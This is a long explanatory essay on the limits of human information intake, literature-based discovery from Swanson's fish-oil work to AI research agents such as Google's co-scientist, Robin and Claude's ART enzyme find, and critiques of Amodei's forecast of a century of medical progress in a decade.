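People are limited in how much they can keep in mind as well as how much they can take in. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at seven items, plus or minus two, a figure that still appears in newer work such as *Artificial Stupidity*. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true capacity is about four. People usually remember between three and five items when experimenters prevent the repeating and grouping that Faloon relied on.

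This makes it hard to reason about several interacting causes. Suppose a drug works only in women over 60 with healthy kidneys. To understand the result, a doctor has to consider four variables together: the drug, sex, age and kidney function. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs of such interactions. The participants were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

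A computer can check far more combinations than a person can. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four, and a program can test them all in seconds. But if it accepts every result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, which is a common standard, it will report about 57 of the 1,140 groups of three even when none of them has an effect. A machine that considers many variables at once also needs much more data to tell real patterns from accidental ones.

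Concepts partly help people work within the limit, as chunks do for chess masters. A doctor can think of "heart failure" as one item, though it stands for a long list of symptoms and causes. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index entry whose content is already in the listener's head. Ten bits can select one of about 1,000 things a person knows, however complicated each is, so a low rate of intake does not mean that people can think only simple thoughts. Mathematicians do this on a large scale. Xie and Alanwar cite an analysis of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics where each definition builds on earlier ones. Written out in full, the definitions grow exponentially longer with each layer, but as mathematicians write them, they stay about the same length.

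### A difference between men's and women's eyes

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to predict the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, using data from 284,335 patients. The network also learned to tell men's retinas from women's, which eye doctors did not know was possible. Given one photograph of each from patients it had not seen, it picked the man's about 97% of the time. Its estimates of a patient's age were off by about three years on average. It was much worse at recognising smokers, one of Yampolskiy's examples of a skill that people lack. Given a smoker and a non-smoker, it picked the smoker only 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

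The network's output did not show how it did this, but researchers have since found some of the features involved. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained a similar system and found that its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69% on eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central area that provides the sharpest vision, so some of the signal probably lies there. Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of the picture influenced their own network and listed 14 possible differences between the sexes. Nine of these appeared in a new set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in another. Men had longer blood vessels with more branches, for example, and a darker area around the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The 26 ophthalmologists in the study did no better than chance at first, but improved greatly after learning what to look for.

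An ophthalmologist who looked at one photograph from each of the 284,335 patients for ten seconds would finish in about 100 working days, so the number of patients did not stop doctors from noticing. But at 10 bits per second, the ophthalmologist would take in only about 100 bits from each photograph, and would use those to look for signs of disease. Doctors also had no reason to work out a patient's sex from the photograph, because it was already in the notes.

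Experts had looked at this real pattern for decades without seeing it. It doesn't fully support LeCun's claim that the world may contain structure people aren't equipped to perceive, because once researchers knew the difference existed, they could measure parts of it and teach it to doctors. The finding has little medical use in itself. It matters for discovery because the same method could reveal an early sign of disease that nobody knows to look for.

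### Learning more from less

In many areas people need far less data than machines. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, some 28,000 times the higher figure. In the study by Dubey and colleagues, the game-playing program needed over 1,000 times as many actions as people did.

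The comparison with Llama is somewhat unfair, because the model learned about medicine, law, programming and many languages, and no 20-year-old has learned all of that. Learning only grammar takes much less text. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries learn much of English grammar.

LeCun rejects the idea that children learn from little data. By his estimate, which Xie and Alanwar quote, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day would have taken in only about 80 megabytes by that age. The figures differ by a factor of more than ten million because LeCun counts everything that reaches the brain, while Zheng and Meister count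 only what affects behaviour. Children may not be particularly efficient learners if they learn how objects move and look from the whole visual stream, but they are extraordinarily efficient if Zheng and Meister are right that the brain keeps little of it.

Children also start with priors, which Chollet's measure of intelligence would count against them. Zheng and Meister calculate from the size of the genome that evolution could have supplied at most 0.8 gigabytes of these, even if every base helped to determine the brain's wiring, which is certainly not the case. So innate knowledge can explain some of a child's advantage over a machine, but it can't be a huge store of facts about the world.

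### Ways round the limit

Statistics lets one person use more evidence than they could take in, by reducing thousands of cases to a few numbers. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, against 27 of the others. Nearly all men in Britain smoked at the time, so no doctor could have seen this difference from their own patients, but anyone can understand the two numbers.

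Instruments can also filter out some data before people see it. In 2012, while physicists at CERN were looking for the Higgs boson, bunches of protons crossed inside the ATLAS detector about 20 million times a second, and automatic filters kept a few hundred of these crossings each second. Thousands of people then shared the analysis. A 2015 paper on the particle's mass lists more than 5,000 authors.

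A group can process more evidence by dividing the work, but its members still have to communicate through speech and writing, at tens of bits per second. If two colleagues each know half of an answer, neither will see it until one tells the other. The scientific literature is large and growing, so many such halves may never be read by the same person.

Zheng and Meister expect that a faster connection through a brain implant would make little difference, since the limit is in thinking itself. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory whom they thank in the paper's acknowledgments, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

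### Problems that need volume and problems that need an idea

How much the limit matters depends on how long a problem's answer is. A problem with a short answer may take only a little data and the right idea. Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years to go round it, and both 1.524³ and 1.881² are about 3.54. Six planets were known at the time, so Kepler had only 12 numbers to explain, which anyone can read in a minute. He looked for the connection for more than 20 years before he found it in 1618. Reading faster would not have helped him, though a machine that tried thousands of formulas might have found it in a moment.

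In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined genetic data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 places in the genome where small differences are associated with height. Together these explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Nearly all of the effects are tiny, and no known rule replaces the list. Producing the list required a computer and large amounts of data, and it is too long for anyone to hold in their head.

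Some problems need both a large amount of data and a theory to guide the search. Physicists needed an enormous amount of data to find the Higgs boson, but they knew what to look for because of a few short theoretical papers from 1964, including a two-page paper by Peter Higgs.

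## Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome: findings that nobody had read together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a medical treatment that he had worked out entirely by reading other people's articles. Some were about fish oil. In the 1970s Danish researchers had found that the Inuit of Greenland, who ate a great deal of fish and seal, had few heart attacks and slow-clotting blood, and many studies of fish oil followed. The other articles were about Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, turning the skin white and numb.

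Fish-oil researchers had reported that the oil makes blood less thick, makes platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot) less likely to stick together, and helps blood vessels relax. Raynaud's researchers had reported thick blood, sticky platelets and easily narrowed vessels in their patients. Swanson was the first to suggest in print that fish oil might therefore help these patients. In a follow-up paper in 1987 he compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on how similar changes in the blood might relieve Raynaud's. Almost no article cited work from both groups, so a reader who followed the references in one group would not have come across the other.

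Swanson called such ideas "undiscovered public knowledge". Researchers now call the search for them literature-based discovery, which means forming new hypotheses by combining published findings that nobody had connected.

### From A to B to C

Swanson's reasoning connects A (fish oil) to C (Raynaud's) through B (the thickness of the blood). Some articles report that A changes B, and others report that B is abnormal in patients with C. If no article connects A with C, then "A may help with C" is a new hypothesis.

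It may also be false, because B could be a result of the disease rather than a cause. Aspirin lowers a fever and malaria causes one, but aspirin doesn't cure malaria. Drug companies have made costly mistakes of this kind. People with more HDL, or "good", cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72%. In a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 of those taking the drug died, compared with 59 of those not taking it, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006.

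A hypothesis is more likely to be right when several Bs support it. Suppose each published link has a 70% chance of being right, a figure invented for illustration. A chain of two links then has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of holding. Swanson had three chains, through blood thickness, platelets and blood vessels. If they were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 1 − 0.51³, or about 87%. Real chains are seldom independent, and even one that holds may have too small an effect to help anybody.

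Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College tested fish oil by giving 32 patients either 12 capsules of it a day or 12 of olive oil, without telling them which. They cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in one finger. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, benefited.

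Among patients with primary Raynaud's, five of 11 on fish oil later had no attack in the cold, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The doctors reported this difference as just significant (p = 0.05), but the groups were very small. If fish oil did nothing and six of these 20 patients were going to improve anyway, chance alone would put five or more of those six in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time.

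In a letter about the trial, Swanson wrote that it supported his main point, that logically connected literatures that have no contact are a possible source of new knowledge. It is less clear whether his article prompted the trial. The doctors may well have had the idea independently, since they gave their own reason, that these fatty acids improve the way blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, and Kremer had already tested fish oil in rheumatoid arthritis. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment, and doctors usually prescribe drugs such as nifedipine instead.

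In 1988 Swanson found eleven chains of this kind between magnesium and migraine. One was that drugs called calcium channel blockers can prevent migraine, and magnesium naturally blocks the same channels. In 1996 Andreas Peikert and colleagues reported a trial of 81 patients in which attacks fell by about 42% with magnesium and 16% with a placebo. Another German trial that year, with 69 patients, found no benefit, since about 29% of each group improved. By the calculation above, at least one of eleven chains would be almost certain to hold, but the two trials gave conflicting results on whether magnesium helps.

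### Why specialists miss such links

People with Raynaud's usually see rheumatologists, while most of the interest in fish oil came from researchers on diet and heart disease. These groups read different journals and went to different conferences. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that progress causes this kind of specialisation, through what he called the burden of knowledge. The more a field has discovered, the longer newcomers have to study before they can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and work with people who know the rest.

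Jones looked for both responses in American patents granted from 1975 to 1999. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Teams grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became about 6% less likely per decade to switch to another field.

These trends could have other causes. Employers may demand more qualifications than the work requires, and cheaper travel and communication make large teams easier to run. But Jones also found that, as his explanation predicts, teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where new patents built on more earlier ones.

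Teams make up for specialisation only when somebody knows whom to ask. A rheumatologist could easily have telephoned an expert on fish oil, but only if she already suspected that it might matter. A program that reads every field has an advantage here. PubMed, the American government's index of medical research, lists over 35 million articles, far more than one person could read in a lifetime.

### 450 million pairs

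Reading everything creates a different problem. The librarians who run PubMed label articles with about 30,000 subject headings, and the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 29{,}999}{2} \approx 450 \text{ million}.$$

Subjects such as inflammation and blood pressure come up in nearly every branch of medicine, so a program can link almost any two topics through some B. Such a chain is therefore very weak evidence that the two are related.

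Suppose that one pair in 10,000 has an undiscovered useful link, making 45,000 in all, and that a program recognises 99% of these and wrongly accepts 1% of the other pairs. It would report about 44,550 real links and 4.5 million false ones, so only about one suggestion in a hundred would be correct. These figures are invented, and real programs are much less accurate. But even a program this good would produce far more suggestions than laboratories could test, and hospitals could test fewer still, because each clinical trial takes months or years.

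In the 1990s, Swanson and the psychiatrist Neil Smalheiser built a program called Arrowsmith. A user named two topics, and Arrowsmith listed the words that appeared both in titles of articles on the first topic and in titles of articles on the second. The user then had to judge which of these words pointed to a real connection between the topics.

### Testing programs on discoveries that came later

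The builders of many early programs checked whether their programs could rediscover the links between fish oil and Raynaud's and between magnesium and migraine. This is a weak test, because the builders knew the answers and could adjust a program until it found them. A fairer test is to give a program only articles published before a certain year and check its predictions against what scientists found afterwards.

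In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues used this method on materials science. They trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The program then ranked materials by how similar their names' lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. The team repeated this using only abstracts published before various cut-off years. The program's top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years as unstudied materials picked at random.

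The result shows that old articles contain clues about future research. However, the test counted a success whenever scientists studied a material, whether or not it turned out to be any good, so a program could do well by predicting which materials would become popular to study. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans found in 2023 that predictions improved by up to 400% when their model also included which scientists knew about which topics. They concluded that the model succeeded by predicting what people would think of.

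Predicting a discovery that people were about to make anyway saves only a little time. Sourati and Evans therefore also adjusted their model to avoid ideas that scientists were likely to reach soon, and they called the results "alien" hypotheses. Swanson's best ideas were of this type, since the people best placed to think of them weren't reading the right journals. But later publications can hardly confirm ideas that scientists are unlikely to pursue, so someone has to test them in a laboratory.

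### Google's AI co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin

Language models may help choose among hypotheses, because they can weigh the details of an argument instead of counting shared words. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, has some parts that write hypotheses and others that criticise them. Pairs of hypotheses then compete in simulated debates, and the results are used to rate each hypothesis, much as chess players are rated. Scientists set the question and decide what to test.

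Google's team first asked the system for drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Several of its suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory, including binimetinib, a drug for skin cancer. A small trial published in 2019 had already given binimetinib to leukaemia patients, few of whom responded. The team then tested three drugs for which it knew of no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. One of them, an experimental compound called KIRA6, inhibited all three types of leukaemia cell tested.

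Gary Peltz at Stanford University asked the system for ways to treat liver scarring. It proposed three types of drug, and two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory, while two drugs Peltz had chosen himself did not. Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against scarring.

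The best-known test was about pieces of DNA that spread between different species of bacteria. José Penadés at Imperial College London had spent about ten years finding out how they do it, and his group had not yet published the answer. The DNA packs itself into a shell of its own and then takes tails from various viruses, and each kind of tail fits different bacteria. Given a short description of the problem, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first within two days. But the material Penadés's team supplied included its own 2023 paper, which reported that the DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés accepted that the parts of the answer were already in print and credited the system with putting them together. This is very close to what Swanson did by hand, except that most of the parts came from one research group.

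Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also uses new experimental results. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory data and can suggest the next experiment. FutureHouse presented Robin in May 2025, and *Nature* published the work a year later.

FutureHouse used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris and listed drugs that might do so. People carried out the experiments. One of the drugs that worked blocks an enzyme called ROCK, and Robin then suggested ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. In cells in a dish, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris about 7.5-fold.

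Nobody has shown that the drug helps patients, and researchers had already linked ROCK to this disease. In 2015 Souska Zandi and colleagues reported that blocking ROCK reduced a related kind of damage in mice. Robin connected ROCK with debris in the dry form and picked a drug that doctors already use. Finch's analysis of the first experiments also helped, by giving Robin information that was in no article.

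Most of the large AI companies now sell something similar. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* lists Anthropic's Claude Science, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, Microsoft's Quine and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. These tools combine language models with scientific datasets such as DNA sequences. Anthropic says early users of Claude Science analysed gene activity in single cells and designed gene-editing experiments.

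### Repeats next to an enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents at its own biology laboratory had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses. They store short pieces of virus DNA between repeats of one sequence, and RNA copies of these pieces guide a protein that cuts matching DNA. Biologists have turned this into a tool for editing genes.

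The agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they thought agents could help because ordinary software sorts sequences by features a researcher has chosen in advance, so it misses other unusual features. A human expert can notice these, but databases now hold billions of proteins, too many for experts to examine.

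SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes the search, in which almost 950 agents running on the model Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21 hours on a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins. They collected more than 200,000 genes for possible reverse transcriptases, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, and chose 20 for closer study. Their instructions were to look for unknown partner genes beside the enzyme and did not mention repeats. One agent sent another to check the DNA just before an odd group of the possible reverse transcriptase genes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and reported a "spectacular" series of repeats.

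Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, and occurs mainly in very large viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports a narrower claim, that the company was first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein. The gaps between ART's repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and ART has none of the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins.

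Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) quotes him as saying that these are the same genes in the same viruses. He calls them "jumbotrons". By his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules that go with them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. His group had published none of this. But Mestre had used Claude for three years and given it drafts of his dissertation, and he said that it also had access to some of his Google Drive files and Slack messages.

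### What the machine contributed

In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre said he has no proof that Anthropic's model learned from his files. He thinks it more likely that the company's biologists already knew a lot and guided the search. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot see those conversations.

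According to Yoon and colleagues, the transcripts of the search show that Claude recognised the repeats when it read the DNA itself, and the team traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That is fairly good evidence that the agent noticed the pattern in the data. It doesn't settle why another agent had sent it to that stretch of DNA. If the model knew anything from Mestre's drafts, that knowledge could have affected the choice. One way to find out would be to give the same database and instructions to a model from a company that Mestre had shared nothing with.

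The steps in the discovery came from several sources:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing reverse transcriptases as the subject | Anthropic's biologists |
| Preparing the database | Experts, before the search began, according to Mestre |
| Collecting 200,000 genes and choosing 20 candidates | Claude agents |
| Noticing the repeats | A Claude agent, and Mestre's group earlier, by his account |
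| Recording the RNA in infected bacteria | Other researchers, in a study published in 2022 |
| Showing that *E. coli* bacteria make RNA from the repeats | Anthropic's biologists |
| Finding out what the system does | Nobody so far |

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack and at pursuing many dead ends quickly. He noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

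Both points fit the evidence. Standard CRISPR search programs are usually set to look for much shorter gaps, so they would tend to miss ART's repeats, although anyone who suspected the repeats were there could have found them by adjusting the settings. Claude's contribution was to notice something it had no instructions to look for, among far more sequences than a person could examine. Mestre's group seems to have noticed it too, with fewer sequences and more time. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If so, people were already close to this area, and the agents may have brought the finding forward by only a few months or years.

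The pattern could still turn out to be important or to have no use. Japanese researchers came across CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them to resist viruses until 2007. Amodei told the UN Security Council that ART "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", but Anthropic has not yet shown that its enzyme is active.

### Facts that are not in any article

Swanson found his idea without an experiment, but somebody had to put patients' hands in cold water to measure how long their fingers would stay warm. ART's function is likewise not in any database, though existing data did help with one question. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the researchers behind the 2022 study had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria without studying ART, and that Anthropic's team found the small RNA molecules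 in their data. Mestre says that his group had analysed the same recordings. Nobody has recorded what these molecules do.

So these systems can find a new connection or an unreported pattern when the evidence already exists, which could be very valuable. Their success gives much less reason to expect that a better reader would find an effect no instrument has measured, though such a reader might suggest which experiment to do next, as Robin did.

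Published articles are also a biased sample of what people know. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the records that companies had to give the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made them look positive. A program that read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. Better reasoning might have raised suspicion, but it would not have revealed the 22 unpublished trials.

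Much of the missing evidence belongs to companies. Xataka's *Anthropic no ha conseguido comprar los datos de las biotech* reports that biotechnology firms have declined to license their data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ron Alfa, chief executive of Noetik, one of those firms, asked why his company would need to exist if it licensed its data. The data include laboratory notebooks and unpublished failed trials. Without these data, a program that searches the literature for new uses of drugs will sometimes propose one that a company has already tried and abandoned.

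## A century of progress in a decade: the forecast and its critics

Companies don't share some of the evidence a discovery machine would need, and much of the rest doesn't exist because nobody has done the experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to get past this by running the research itself, including the experiments. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecast that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before moving to AI, admits that his guesses could easily be wrong.

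### Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up

The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives. He prefers this term to AGI and uses it for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and can control laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He used the same definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The forecast relies mostly on the system's speed, the number of copies, and knowledge of more fields than any one person has. It doesn't require the system to learn anything that people can't.

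Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to work out how much this would help. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from another pilot. He applies the idea to intelligence by asking how much faster a piece of research would go if the researchers were cleverer, and what would then hold them back. He lists five limits.

| Limit | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
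| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Complexity | In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that far more computing power extends the forecast only a little |
| People and their rules | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
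| Laws of physics | Nothing can travel faster than light |

He thinks these limits will constrain AI at first, but that AI will find ways around most of them. For example, an AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from live animals.

In biology, his case depends on a small number of discoveries, about one a year by his estimate, that drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One reason he gives is that the same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. He also points out that many came from small projects with little money, and that some could have come years earlier. Since most don't depend on one another, many copies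 of an AI could work on different ones at once. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

The evidence for these reasons is mixed. Kilov's evidence that each of a scientist's papers has about the same chance of being a hit suggests that researchers with several great discoveries may have been partly lucky. CRISPR, Amodei's main example of a late discovery, is also less clear than he suggests. Biologists took about 25 years to turn the repeats found in 1987 into a tool. But the clue to what the repeats were for came when Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, compared about 4,500 of the stored pieces of DNA with known sequences. Only 88 resembled anything in the databases, which held far less in the 1980s. Journals rejected his paper several times before one published it in 2005. Cleverer biologists would have saved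 the time lost to the journals, and perhaps some of the years between 2005 and the first programmable CRISPR cutting tool in 2012, but they couldn't have compared the DNA with virus sequences that nobody had recorded.

Amodei also describes what a compressed century would bring, including the prevention of nearly all infectious disease and a human lifespan of 150 years. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more, and notes that the death rate has been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace it would be 36% of today's rate after 50 years (0.98⁵⁰) and 13% after 100, and a 95% cut would take about 148 years. Fitting a century of progress at the current rate into a decade therefore wouldn't be enough to reach 95%, and AI would also have to find better treatments than the trend implies.

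### From a conditional forecast to a date

Hassabis has made equally large claims. In April 2025 he said AI could help cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade, according to Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA*. He has also suggested that AI could shorten drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

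His hopes go beyond medicine. In an older profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he says he expects AGI to master "cancer, climate change, energy" and several other subjects. Its writer adds that AGI will discover new sources of energy by reading more physics papers in a second than a person could in a thousand lifetimes. In a June 2025 interview with *Wired*, Hassabis listed new energy sources among what he calls "root-node" problems, whose solutions would open up many further lines of research.

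Amodei and Hassabis disagree about how soon the necessary AI will arrive. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei expected AI to reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, while Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. Hassabis thinks AI has yet to propose an important new conjecture, which he considers much harder than proving someone else's.

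Amodei has since become more definite about dates:

| When he said it | Forecast | Years it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A compressed century, 7 to 12 years away if AI advances quickly | 2031 to 2036 |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI is likely if present trends last another year or two | 2032 to 2038, with 5 to 10 years added |
| September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
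| November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade | Before the end of 2036 |

The June statement comes from his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He made the September forecast in a post on the 13th and repeated it on the 23rd, the day Anthropic announced ART (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In 2024 the forecast period was to begin only when powerful AI arrived, but by September he was counting from the present.

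He made the November forecast in a video for investors shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so he had a financial reason to sound optimistic. But he was more careful after the shares began trading. According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he repeated the claim of a century of progress in a decade but added, "all we have are early results", and said that experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

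### How much a better mind could learn from little data

Amodei's forecast depends on large numbers of minds about as good as the best human ones. A bolder claim is that a much better mind would need fewer experiments because it would learn more from each.

Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a disease in mice, and an experiment can show whether that gene is in any group the researcher chooses. Testing one gene at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, but testing half the genes, then half of those that remain, and so on, takes only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At a week per experiment, that is ten weeks instead of almost ten years. But no researcher, however clever, could be sure of finding the gene with fewer than ten yes/no answers.

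Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how far people are from this kind of limit. In a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. They stop after about seven weeks, having sent half a megabyte. Scientists work out that the pattern is a picture from a universe with five dimensions of space. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders, who think far more slowly, assume they are dealing with beginners.

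Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

In a video at 30 frames a second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen 5.4 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. The second distance is four times the first, which suggests that distance grows with the square of the time. Near the Earth, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly one part in a billion, and a billionth of 21.8 mm is less than the width of an atom. So a powerful enough mind might think of general relativity after watching the video, but no webcam could show that it was right and Newton wrong. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he says only that the theory would be under consideration, perhaps as a less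 likely hypothesis than Newton's.

Einstein's case supports both sides. He needed very few facts to arrive at general relativity, but one that convinced him was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers had worked out from observations going back to 1697. A brilliant person in 1690 would not have had this evidence.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, published the opposite view a few months after Yudkowsky's story. In *Thinkism* (2008), he uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything published, because the literature doesn't contain the answer, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but someone still has to check the simulation against real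 cells, which live at their own speed.

Kelly was criticising the prediction that a superintelligence would solve nearly everything within days. Amodei rejects that prediction too, and both use particle physics as their example of missing data. Kelly accepts that AI could speed up science a great deal and would ask questions that no human would ask. They disagree about how much of the work is thinking. Kelly suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science, but he doesn't measure how small. In the gene example, all ten experiments still have to happen, but better thinking removes the need for the other 490.

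### Four years of thinking in a twelve-year programme

A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{k}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the time spent on the part that gets faster, *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a hypothetical research programme lasts 12 years, with 4 spent on thinking (reading, planning and analysis) and 8 on experiments and trials, so *p* is 4/12, or one third. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years instead of 4, the programme takes 8.4 years, and *S* is about 1.43. If the thinking becomes infinitely fast, the programme still takes 8 years, and *S* is 12/8 = 1.5. Going from a tenfold to an infinite speed-up saves less than five months.

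For the whole programme to go ten times faster, thinking would have to take up at least 90% of the time, or 10.8 of the 12 years. In medicine it takes up far less. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reports that drug company executives point out that trials, regulatory review and tests in animals and people make up most of the 10 to 12 years it takes to develop a drug.

Covid vaccines are a real example. Moderna, an American company, settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of about 11 months.

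### What the formula leaves out

But Moderna could design a vaccine in two days only because researchers working on related viruses had found years earlier how to lock the spike protein into the shape that best trains the immune system. The formula takes the steps of a programme as given, so it leaves out the value of ideas like this one, which make a step shorter or unnecessary.

It also covers only programmes that succeed. Suppose one programme in ten succeeds (an invented figure) and each team runs one programme at a time to the end. Better choices at the start would raise the success rate, and instant thinking would cut each programme from 12 years to 8. The table shows how many successes the same teams would have each year, compared with now.

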